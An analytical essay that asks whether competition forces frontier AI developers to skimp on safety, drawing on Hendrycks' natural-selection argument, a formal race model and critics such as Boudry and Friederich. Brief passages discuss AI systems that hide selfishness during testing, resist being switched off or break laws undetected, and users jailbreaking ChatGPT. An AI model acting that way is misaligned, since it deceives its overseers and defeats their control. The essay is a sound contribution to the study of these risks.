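# Do differences in safety choices among frontier AI developers refute competitive determinism?

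## What competitive determinism claims and who the frontier developers are

Competitive determinism is the claim that competition leaves an AI developer no lasting choice about how careful to be. A company that tests a model for longer than its rivals do, or keeps one off the market, loses time and probably customers. If the loss is large enough, every company will end up about as careful as its rivals let it be, whatever its founders believe. Someone who accepts this has little reason to care which company leads the field, or who runs it and how, and good reason to look for laws or agreements that would bind all the companies at once.

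The companies do not all behave alike. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put off pretraining its next model until at least January, citing safety and security, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from an enormous body of text. That same month Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, its most powerful model according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026). The contrast is imperfect, since Anthropic also announced two new models that month, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. But people who doubt that competition decides everything have this kind of difference in mind, and whether it counts against competitive determinism depends on how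 strong a version of the claim they are disputing.

### Three strengths of the claim

In its strict form, competitive determinism holds that any developer in the same position would act in the same way. If two companies swapped managers but kept their money, computing power, customers and rivals, each company would go on as before. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to the standard model of such a trap, in which each party does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

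Two developers in the same position behaving differently would be enough to refute the strict claim. "Position" has to mean outward circumstances, such as capital, customers and distance from the nearest rival. If it also included the chief executive's beliefs, almost any difference in conduct could be explained as a difference in position, and the claim would survive only because no evidence could count against it.

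In the bounded form, which is weaker, competition limits what a developer can do but leaves it a range of options. A developer that spent all its computing power on safety tests would soon have nothing to sell, and one that did no testing might lose its corporate customers or draw scrutiny from a regulator. A developer's "room for choice" is the range of conduct between those extremes that it can adopt without losing its place among its rivals.

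Let *c* be a developer's degree of care and *p* its position. The strict claim is that *c* = *f*(*p*), so position alone determines the degree of care. The bounded claim is only that *L*(*p*) ≤ *c* ≤ *U*(*p*), where *L* and *U* are the lowest and highest degrees of care the developer can sustain in that position. The gap between *L* and *U* is the developer's room for choice, and the strict claim is the special case in which the gap is zero.

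Hardly anyone thinks competition places no limits on developers' safety choices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, but he also concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". The disagreement is therefore about how much choice competition leaves. If developers can only choose between two and three weeks of testing, the claim that competition merely limits their choices is effectively determinism, but that seems the wrong word if they can choose anything from giving a model away to withholding it altogether.

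Defenders of the long-run form say that choices vary now but selection eventually removes the costly ones. Selection changes a population because some members grow, survive or are copied more than others, and it can work without anybody changing their mind. For example, suppose two developers start at equal size. One doubles every year, while the other spends more on safety and grows by 80 percent a year. The second developer's share of their combined size falls from half to about 37 percent after five years and about 26 percent after ten. The typical product on the market is then made with less care, although neither company has changed its policy.

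The same example shows that selection can be slow, which matters if the dangerous decisions fall within the next few years. It also means that differences between developers at one point in time cannot refute the long-run claim. But the claim's defenders need to say how long selection takes, since otherwise they could explain away any lasting difference by saying that selection needs more time.

Selection creates survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain visible. Suppose several companies had adopted much higher safety standards, fallen behind and dropped out of the news. Someone surveying today's leading developers would then find a range of safety practices that all seem compatible with staying competitive, and would miss the companies whose failure showed where the limit was. The bias can also run the other way, if the companies that disappeared were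 reckless.

### The argument from variation

The case against competitive determinism usually starts from the differences among developers. In steps, it goes like this:

1. If competition fixed conduct, developers under the same pressure would act alike.
2. The frontier developers are under similar pressure.
3. They act differently.
4. So competition does not fix conduct.

This argument is very nearly valid, but the difference between "same" in premise 1 and "similar" in premise 2 matters. The argument works only if small differences in pressure produce only small differences in conduct, and that can fail where there is a threshold. A developer four months ahead of its nearest rival might safely delay by six weeks, while a developer one month ahead might not. If the first delays and the second doesn't, a strict determinist could have predicted both choices, even though their leads differ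 by only three months.

People who think competition decides developers' conduct accept premise 1, which is roughly their view. They dispute premise 2, arguing that the developers have different funds, customers and leads over rivals, and that these explain the differences in behaviour. Some also dispute premise 3, because they think developers differ mainly in what they announce and much less in anything that costs them money.

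Those who think developers have real room for choice accept all the premises and the conclusion, but they need to defend premises 2 and 3. Even if they succeed, they have shown only that the gap between *L* and *U* is greater than zero, which is far from showing that it is wide enough to matter for safety.

The view that selection removes differences over time conflicts with premise 1. On this view, competition can eventually determine how developers act even if they differ widely before then, so developers under the same pressure need not act alike at any given moment. Someone who holds this view can fully accept premises 2 and 3.

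Much of the evidence for premise 3 comes from the developers themselves. Several publish a safety framework, a policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. This policy may include a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if safeguards fall short of a stated standard. Developers also often publish a system card with a new model, reporting their tests and safeguards. These documents are useful, but companies have an interest in how they describe themselves. The same applies to Amodei's statement that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The actual differences between two companies may therefore be larger or smaller than their accounts suggest.

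### The developers

A frontier developer is a company whose best models are at or near the highest capability then available. The group has no sharp boundary. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. Mistral is further still from the leaders, at least in money, where dpa-AFX's *Mistral sammelt 3 Milliarden Euro für KI-Expansion ein* (2026) puts the big American companies far ahead. A narrow definition might leave out three of the eight companies below. They belong in the comparison partly because they differ most from the others over open weights, the release of a model's parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. This is one of the plainer differences in conduct because a developer cannot take back weights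 once other people have copies.

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a public benefit corporation (a company that pledges to balance shareholders' interests with the public good) under the control of a nonprofit foundation. Microsoft held about 27 percent after the restructuring of October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*, probably less now. Private investors supply much of its capital, most recently at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reported. It keeps most of its weights closed.
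- Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, is a public benefit corporation too. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the offering, together with a private placement, raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). It does not release the weights of its Claude models.
- Google DeepMind belongs to Google and so to the listed company Alphabet, which can pay for it out of advertising and its other businesses. The Gemini models are closed; a smaller family, Gemma, has open weights.
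- Meta, the listed owner of Facebook and Instagram, likewise funds its AI work mainly from advertising. It has released open weights, most prominently those of its Llama models.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became part of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, as Isidore reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX acquires xAI, merging his two most ambitious companies* (2026), and took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). SpaceX raised $75 billion on the stock market in June. xAI has published the weights of some older Grok models.
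- DeepSeek, in China, lived on money from its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund until June 2026, when it first let in outside investors, most of them without voting rights; the round came to about $7.4 billion, roughly two-fifths of it from Liang himself, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. A later round brought in nearly $16 billion, with state-backed institutions among the investors, as The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported. It releases open weights.
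- Alibaba, the listed Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, develops its Qwen models in-house and pays for them from its wider business. It has opened the weights of many of them and kept some of the strongest closed.
- Mistral, in France, is a private company that raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, with Samsung Electronics leading the round, according to IO+'s *Mistral raises €3 billion for the development of European AI* (2026). Open weights are central to what it sells.

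The interests of these eight companies sometimes overlap. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), Google was among the buyers in Anthropic's private placement, so it gains something when a direct rival does well.

### The pressures

Competition reaches a developer through particular people and institutions, and they do not all push towards less care.

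Customers want capable models at a low price and can compare them. The Decoder calculated that after DeepSeek made a large discount on its V4 Pro model permanent, the model was roughly 11 times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for input text and 35 times cheaper for output text. Customers also dislike safeguards that get in their way. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, the launch post for a mid-sized model, Google advertises strong protection against misuse and, in the same sentence, how seldom the model refuses legitimate work. By Google's own figures, it refused 1.98 percent of the tasks on one test. A business that gives software agents access to its own files has reasons to want both strong protection and few refusals.

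Investors supply the money for computing power, and their willingness to do so changes. OpenAI set out in 2026 to raise $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then scaled back its plan during a fall in AI shares, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic was still unprofitable and had $6.2 billion of debt when it listed, and the new demand for profits is likely to test its founding commitment to humanity's benefit, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). Investor pressure is uneven, since Google and Meta can draw on large existing businesses and most of DeepSeek's first outside investors cannot vote. This unevenness already poses some difficulty for premise 2.

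Skilled staff are scarce and can leave. Leading researchers including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI after the boardroom crisis of 2023, warning that the company put growth ahead of safety. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 researchers asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodei thinks recruitment can also lead rivals to improve their practices. He writes that when candidates tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become more interested in it. This is part of what Anthropic calls a race to the top, in which one developer's good practice pushes rivals to match it. Amodei's evidence for this effect of recruitment is his own recollection of hiring.

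Governments can require tests, forbid a release or refuse permission for a data centre. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reportedly pushed for changes to OpenAI's corporate structure before its restructuring. Companies also try to shape government policy, and not all of them ask for the same thing. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and that it would help build the systems for a credible pause. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

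Competition between countries also matters because a developer or a government can always point to a competitor abroad that will not wait. Amodei himself opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. But his own estimates leave some time for delay. A lead of six to 12 months over Chinese models is several times longer than the six weeks or so that Anthropic gave up, though a lead of a few months over another American company leaves much less time.

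## The view that competition settles how developers behave

People who hold this view need an argument that careful companies lose ground to less careful ones. They don't have to think that developers are greedy or insincere about safety, and they can grant that every chief executive would like to be careful.

### Natural selection among AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, gives the fullest case for this view. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. By "selfish" he means that a system behaves in ways that help it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it has any intentions. A program that puts someone out of work can be selfish in this sense.

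Natural selection doesn't need genes. Hendrycks takes his conditions for it from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ.
2. Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

Hendrycks thinks AI development easily meets all three conditions. Many organisations build AI systems and adapt them to different purposes, so the systems vary. New systems resemble old ones because developers reuse the designs and data that worked, and copy their rivals. Some systems win far more users than others. He compares this to the history of web browsers. Microsoft stopped users from removing Internet Explorer, but they still left it for Google's Chrome, and Microsoft's current browser uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

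Behind the three conditions is the Price equation, which describes how a trait's average changes in a population. If each member keeps its own trait unchanged, the equation reduces to

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

where *z* is the trait, *w* is the factor by which its bearer multiplies, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. Take the two equal-sized developers from the earlier example, one doubling every year and the more careful one growing by 80 percent. Give the first a care score of 0 and the second a score of 1. The covariance is −0.05 and the average growth factor is 1.9, so average care, weighted by size, falls from 0.5 to about 0.47 in a year. But the equation works for any trait. It can't tell anyone whether care really does slow growth, and that is the point in dispute.

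Hendrycks argues that scruples put an AI at a competitive disadvantage because they limit its options. If one company tells its AI agent "don't break the law" and another tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law", the second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it has an advantage whenever one of the extra options works better. He thinks developers face a similar temptation to take shortcuts on safety. He grants that there are commercial reasons to make models safer, but thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. He therefore expects that even if some developers build AI that puts people first, others will outcompete them with less scrupulous AI.

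This is plausible, but extra options only help a company if using them costs less than it brings in. A fine or a lost customer can turn the gain into a loss. Hendrycks partly allows for this, since his unscrupulous agent risks getting caught only when the profits exceed the fines. How often the gains exceed the losses in AI is a factual question, and the answer could differ between a hospital's chatbot and a hacker's.

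Hendrycks argues from the history of AI that developers gave up some control at each step for the sake of performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, was more versatile but much harder to understand. Large language models then developed abilities that nobody had planned, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had got it to explain how to build a bomb.

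That is good evidence that a whole field will give up a safety property when the method that lacks it works far better, but much weaker evidence about differences between companies. All the frontier developers use deep learning, the family of methods behind AlphaZero and ChatGPT, but this doesn't determine how long each of them tests a model or whether it publishes the weights.

Selection among AI systems also differs from selection among the companies that make them. Hendrycks thinks selection could act on AI very quickly, because its effect depends on the number of generations, and future AI systems might go through many in minutes. Companies are replaced far more slowly. Selection could also happen inside a single company, which keeps the models that perform well and drops the rest, without any developer losing ground to another. Someone could therefore accept his conclusion about AI systems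 and still doubt that careful developers will disappear.

Hendrycks proposes regulation, among other remedies, and says that coordination on an unprecedented scale could thwart natural selection by preventing the competition it depends on. So his determinism applies to companies and countries left to compete, which is also the case of most interest for policy.

### Free choices and predictable outcomes

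An obvious objection is that developers do make choices. They argue about a release for weeks and sometimes delay it. In 2015, well before the current race, the political scientist Allan Dafoe gave what is probably the best answer to this objection.

Dafoe tried to rescue the term "technological determinism", which scholars had mostly used to dismiss one another. He used it for a family of claims that stress technology's tendency to develop by its own logic, or its power to shape society. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the other. For example, a historian might think that the railway transformed society but that people could easily have decided against building it. Competitive determinism belongs with the claims about technology's own logic, since on this view the people who build AI have little control over how they build it.

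The rival school, constructivism, emphasizes how people's choices and social circumstances shape technology. Dafoe thinks each side can be right under certain conditions, most prominently the scale of analysis. Suppose ten countries each debate whether to adopt a new weapon, and four decide against it. Over the next century, two of the four lose wars to better-armed neighbours, and the other two change their minds. A historian who studies one war ministry for one year will find a real debate that could have gone either way, while one who compares the ten countries across the century will find that every survivor has the weapon.

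Dafoe calls the mechanism "military–economic adaptationism", meaning that economic and military competition constrain technology and society to develop together along certain paths. He treats it as a special case of a broader theory of selection that can also cover the constructivists' cases.

Eight AI companies over a few years is a small scale, and at that scale Dafoe's theory predicts visible choices. The differences among today's developers therefore don't refute the theory, just as they don't refute the long-run claim about selection. But the theory gives little reason to think that competition forces any particular decision this year.

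The most outspoken determinists drop nearly all such qualifications. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already roughly settled which technologies humanity will develop and in what order. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They say AI that fully replaces workers will come because it will be much more useful than AI that assists them. In their view, "the only real choice" is whether to hasten its arrival or wait for somebody else to build it.

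Barnett and colleagues draw much of their evidence from inventions that several people made at once. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also discuss technologies that people seem to have rejected. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas can replace it, but that nuclear weapons have no substitute and that many countries built them despite efforts to stop them. They admit that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but reply that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a meaningful advantage, so one generation's decision not to do it is weak evidence against their view.

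Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, compares this view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago has his own business interest as co-founder of Workshop Labs, which works on AI that serves individual users. He points out that the peoples of ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. His main example of deliberate steering is renewable energy, which governments and investors funded until it could compete with fossil fuels. This shows that people can redirect a technology, but it took subsidies, which change the terms on which companies compete. A determinist like Hendrycks would welcome a similar change for AI safety.

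Drago's more serious charge is that nothing could prove Mechanize wrong. If people forgo a technology, defenders of Mechanize's view can reply that the advantage wasn't decisive or that not enough time has passed. The charge is unfair in the case of cloning, because anyone could have pointed to the slow payoff in advance. It has some force elsewhere, because the essay sets no date by which a society that holds out has to give in.

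Drago also finds it telling that the essay ends with a hiring notice, since an inevitable outcome wouldn't need recruits. This is a weaker point, because Barnett and colleagues say openly that people can speed things up. But that admission weakens their case, because people who can choose the timing can also choose how long a society has to prepare. *Water Above the Ocean*, written by a self-described technodeterminist, makes a similar point about the British Empire. America, Canada and India were all going to become independent eventually, but hundreds of thousands of people died when India became independent, while Canada's transition was slow and orderly. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the essay ignores the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together.

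Mechanize's essay is about which technologies will exist. Even if the essay is right about everything and full automation is certain, the company that achieves it could still have tested its models for either two weeks or six months. A determinist needs a separate argument to show that competition also settles how careful developers are.

### The race model

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had drawn such extreme conclusions without a formal model, when evolutionary biology and economics have many. He said a model should include two things. People copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and most people don't want a ruthless assistant. They can also set terms that reward an AI system for doing what they want, much as employers do with staff. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich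 make a related point by comparing AI development to the domestication of animals.

A formal model of competition between developers had existed for ten years by then. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. (In the previous section, *c* stood for care, which is *s* here.) A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels have no effect on the risk, because their AI never comes first.

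A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's advantage over the team in second place. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its own safety level, the leader's safety is

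*s*<sub>top</sub> = Δ/*e* if Δ is less than *e*, and 1 otherwise.

For example, if the leader's capability is 0.9, the second team's is 0.7, and enmity is 0.5, a leader that chose complete safety would score −0.1. The second team could beat that with a safety level just under 0.8, which would be worth almost 0.8 to it, compared with 0.5 if the leader won. So it would cut its safety, and the leader would have to cut its own in response.

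The teams stop cutting safety when the leader reaches 0.4. The leader's score is then 0.5, and the second team would have to go below 0.2 to win. Winning would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so the second team no longer gains by undercutting. The leader wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

In general, the second team gains by undercutting as long as *s*<sub>top</sub> − Δ is greater than *s*<sub>top</sub>(1 − *e*), which is the same as saying that *s*<sub>top</sub> is greater than Δ/*e*. A few more cases show how much depends on the lead:

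| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Leader's safety at *e* = 0.5 | Chance of disaster | Leader's safety at *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0.5 | 50% |

So the leader's safety rises with its lead. This matters for the argument from variation because the model gives competition as much power as a determinist could claim for it, yet still predicts that developers will differ. In the worked example, the second team's safety has to be about 0.2 to hold the leader at 0.4. If it were higher, the leader could take more care and still win. The two teams want the same things, but the leader is twice as careful because it is ahead.

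The prediction depends partly on what the teams know. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level. If each team knows only its own capability, the more capable teams choose more safety. Real developers probably know more than their own capability but less than everyone's, since they can test rivals' released models but not the ones still in training.

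More knowledge of capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is one half if the teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, and two thirds if they know every team's capability. With five teams and full knowledge, it rises to five sixths.

A determinist who relies on this model makes a testable claim. The leader should be the most careful developer and should become less careful as its rivals catch up. It would be hard to explain a company that stayed just as careful after losing its lead, or a leader that was less careful than the company behind it.

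People's values also matter more in the model than they first appear to. The worked example uses the second team's enmity, because that team decides whether to undercut. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but mention letting it vary between teams as a possible refinement. Suppose the leader's managers have an enmity of 0.25 and the second team's managers have an enmity of 0.5. The leader's safety is 0.4, as before. If the two teams swap managers, the second team becomes less eager to undercut, and the leader's safety rises to 0.8. If the strict form of competitive determinism were true, the swap would have no effect.

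The model only partly answers Cowen. It gives a precise account of how rivalry can make developers less careful, which is the part of Hendrycks' case that bears most directly on companies. It doesn't cover AI systems becoming selfish over many generations, because it contains only one race and no copying. It also leaves out both of Cowen's suggestions, since it has no customers and assumes that each unit of safety lowers a team's capability by exactly one unit.

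The result depends heavily on that assumption. If a unit of safety instead reduces capability by *k* units, a team's score is *c* − *ks*, and the leader's safety becomes Δ/(*ke*), up to a maximum of 1. Halving *k* in the worked example raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. If customers liked safe models so much that *k* fell to zero, the second team couldn't get ahead by cutting safety. Hendrycks thinks the commercial rewards for safety are too small to offset its costs, which amounts to saying that *k* is well above zero. The race model can't show whether he is right, because it takes *k* as given.

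*k* also does not have to stay at the level the market sets. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists an "existential race to capture market share" among the things that distort frontier developers' incentives, along with overconfidence and the fact that rivals can benefit from a company's safety research without paying for it. He thinks a carefully designed insurance requirement could correct some of this, though he has an interest in the idea because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. If insurers charged careless developers more, cutting safety would save less money, and a developer with the same lead could be more careful.

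## The view that developers have real room for choice

In the race model, a developer gives up some capability for every unit of safety, and the less capable developer loses. People who think developers have real room for choice dispute one or both of these assumptions. They say that a careful developer may give up very little capability, or that it may give up a good deal and still remain among the leaders.

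Organisation theorists had a similar argument about ordinary companies half a century ago. Many had found statistical links between a company's circumstances and its structure, and concluded that economic constraints produced the structure. John Child (1972), in *Organizational Structure, Environment and Performance*, objected that this left out internal politics, through which the people who hold power decide what the company will do. These decisions, which he called "strategic choice", include how to organise the company, how to change its surroundings and what standard of performance to aim for.

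An AI developer's room for choice depends heavily on how much growth its managers insist on. Managers who would settle for slightly slower growth have some money and time to spare for a delay, while managers who insist on the fastest possible growth have none, even in the same market and against the same rivals. A determinist will answer that investors and customers set the required growth rate and managers only pass it on, but whether that's true depends on the market.

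### Where the room could come from

A developer loses customers during a delay mainly if a rival offers them something better, so it helps to have few rivals. Suppose each rival has an independent 20 percent chance of releasing a better model during a six-week delay. With two rivals, the chance that at least one does is 36 percent. With ten, it is 89 percent. Companies with few rivals also tend to earn higher profits, which can pay for tests. But competition between two developers can be enough to undermine safety, as in the race model.

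High entry costs keep the number of rivals low, so a developer that slows down has to worry about the companies already near the frontier, but much less about a newcomer overtaking it. The protection is incomplete, since Anthropic was a newcomer in 2021 and DeepSeek got within months of the leaders with a hedge fund's money. High costs can also make managers less willing to slow down, because a company that falls far behind may never be able to afford to catch up.

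Fast-growing demand gives a developer more room for choice because its sales can rise even as it loses market share. In the earlier example, the careful developer loses share to a rival that doubles every year, but its own growth of 80 percent a year makes it about 357 times as big after ten years. Growth can delay the competitive pressure for years without removing it, however, because the cost of staying at the frontier may grow as fast as the leader does. If training a leading model always costs a fifth of the faster developer's revenue, it takes a fifth of the careful developer's revenue at the start and 57 percent after ten years.

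Patient investors can sustain a company that doesn't maximise its profits. The economist Milton Friedman came close to saying this in a 1953 passage quoted in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*. He argued that selection makes businesses behave as if they were maximising returns, because a business that behaves otherwise loses resources and survives "only by the addition of resources from outside". Friedman was defending economists' models, but much of frontier AI fits his exception, since several developers rely partly on investors' money or on a parent company's other businesses. While that money lasts, a developer's survival depends partly on what its backers think of its policies. Backers can change their minds, though, as OpenAI's scaled-back fundraising showed.

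If a founder controls the company, impatient investors can't easily force a change of policy. This gives the developer more room to be either more or less cautious, because a founder who cares little about safety is equally hard to overrule.

Customers who pay for reliability most directly weaken the link between competition and neglect of safety, because care then brings in revenue. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation in *The Selfish Machine*. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. They attribute this mainly to passengers' demand for safety, and partly to regulation and better engineering. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the costly legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

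But airline passengers share the risk of a crash, while an AI developer's customers are directly exposed to only some of the risks its models create. A bank that buys an AI agent has good reason to care whether the agent deletes the bank's files, and much less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger make a biological weapon. Customers therefore give developers a commercial motive to prevent some harms and hardly any to prevent others. Boudry and Friederich's second example, nuclear power, has the same problem. In a popular essay with the same title, Boudry (2025) attributes the industry's growing safety mainly to public fear of radiation, and he complains that the resulting regulations are now excessive. This is good evidence that a competitive industry can become safer, but a determinist could also use it to argue for binding rules on AI.

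### Choice and constraint together

Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central perspective and debates in organization theory*, sorted theories of organisations by whether they deal with single organisations or whole populations, and by whether they treat human behaviour as determined or voluntary. Strategic choice theory treats the behaviour of single organisations as voluntary, while natural selection theory treats change in populations as determined. Both can therefore be partly right, much as Dafoe argued about scale. Astley and Van de Ven also included "collective action", in which organisations shape their common surroundings together. An agreement among AI developers to slow down would be an example.

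Lawrence Hrebiniak and William Joyce went further in 1985. According to Lawless and Finch (1989), in *Choice and determinism*, almost everyone before them had assumed that the more the environment decides, the less managers do. Hrebiniak and Joyce treated the two as independent, so that both can be strong or both weak. This gives four combinations. Botha and Orkin (1993), in *Strategies of South African professional firms*, describe the kind of company that belongs in each:

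| | Little choice for managers | Much choice for managers |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong constraint from the environment** | Sellers of near-identical goods, competing on cost | Large companies in heavily regulated industries, which find niches and lobby |
| **Weak constraint from the environment** | Companies in calm conditions with no clear strategy | Innovators that take high risks |

Managers can face strong constraint and still have room for choice, as in the top right cell, because care involves several decisions. A company may have almost no say over how capable its next model has to be, but plenty of say over how long to test it, whether to publish the weights and which laws to support.

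Anthropic probably belongs in the top right cell. It has debts, new shareholders and close rivals, yet its managers delayed pretraining their next model. Google DeepMind fits better at the bottom right, because its parent's other businesses can pay for it through a bad year. These placements are rough, and someone who thinks AI threatens Google's search business might move Google DeepMind up a row. A developer's room for choice doesn't predict whether it will hold back. If these placements are right, Anthropic was under more pressure than Google DeepMind in November 2026, yet only Anthropic held back.

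The scheme is circular if the delay is the evidence that Anthropic had a choice and that choice is then the explanation for the delay. It would be better to measure choice beforehand, for example by asking who holds the votes and how many months the company could last without new money.

The scheme has some support outside AI. Lawless and Finch ran the first test of it, and Lawless and Tegarden (1990) later summarised the result, writing that the four combinations do occur but that the evidence on which strategies work best in each was mixed. Marlin, Lamont and Hoffman (1994), in *Choice situation, strategy, and performance*, got results closer to the theory, with some discrepancies. Botha and Orkin sorted 48 South African professional firms into five groups. Three matched the scheme, one straddled two cells, and the fifth was distinguished by the shared values of its top managers, which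 the scheme leaves out. The fifth group may be relevant to AI, where people often explain a company's policies by its founders' beliefs, but accounting and architecture firms are very different from frontier developers.

### Breeding and blind selection

Hendrycks could accept all this and still say that selection will favour selfish AI systems, whatever their makers intend. Boudry and Friederich agree with him that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. But dog breeding meets them too, and most dogs are friendly, because breeders kill the aggressive ones or stop them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from a broad definition of natural selection that includes breeding, and then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind. Hendrycks mentions the distinction between breeding and blind selection in an appendix, but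 sets it aside on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is whether humans control reproduction. By that test, today's AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which ones to train, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself. It doesn't matter much that engineers can't see how their models work inside, because breeders controlled their animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Boudry and Friederich admit, however, that potato breeders sometimes got poisonous potatoes.

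An AI system might understand the test and hide its selfishness until after its release. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would have to be selfish already, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. Natural selection could be the cause only if selfishness built up over many generations without the designers managing to stop it, and Boudry and Friederich see no good reason to expect that. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't rule out other catastrophes from AI deception.

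Domestication also doesn't guarantee safety. Some breeders want fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Safety depends on what the breeders want, which brings the argument back to competition between companies. Managers within a company choose among models much as a breeder chooses among puppies, but nobody selects the companies that way. Customers and investors together determine which companies grow, mostly without any plan for the industry, and Boudry and Friederich accept that markets can produce results that no participant intended.

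They also concede a good deal to Hendrycks. They would expect AI systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off if the systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources over many generations. They call this "going feral", and they can't rule out that someone will cause it by accident or on purpose. They also grant that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors because it has many uses and is hard to inspect. Boudry adds in his essay that developers in a race may be tempted to release dangerous and untested products. This last concession matters most for the question of how careful companies can be, because a company can cut its testing without any AI system becoming selfish.

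In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry reports that the scientists Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry have since made a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios and "ecosystem" scenarios that nobody controls. So Hendrycks' critics rely heavily on people staying in control of how AI systems reproduce.

### Safeguards and the decision to keep building

Amodei claims that AI's risks depend heavily on its builders' choices. He rejects the idea that the chance of disaster is fixed, because builders decide what safeguards to add, how carefully to train a model, and whether to hold it back when something looks wrong. He has an obvious interest in this view, which is his reason for founding Anthropic and part of the company's appeal to recruits and customers. The view is still plausible for any single model, since good safeguards will make it less dangerous. It's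 less clear for the industry as a whole, where much of the risk may come from the least careful developer.

All of Amodei's examples are about how to build AI. A determinist can accept them and still argue that competition forces every leading company to keep building more capable systems, which matters more. If the main danger comes from capabilities that no safeguard can contain, the freedom to choose safeguards does little to reduce it.

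This objection is serious, but uniform conduct doesn't show that competition caused it. Frontier developers may all build advanced AI because they wanted to, since a company with no such wish would never have become a frontier developer.

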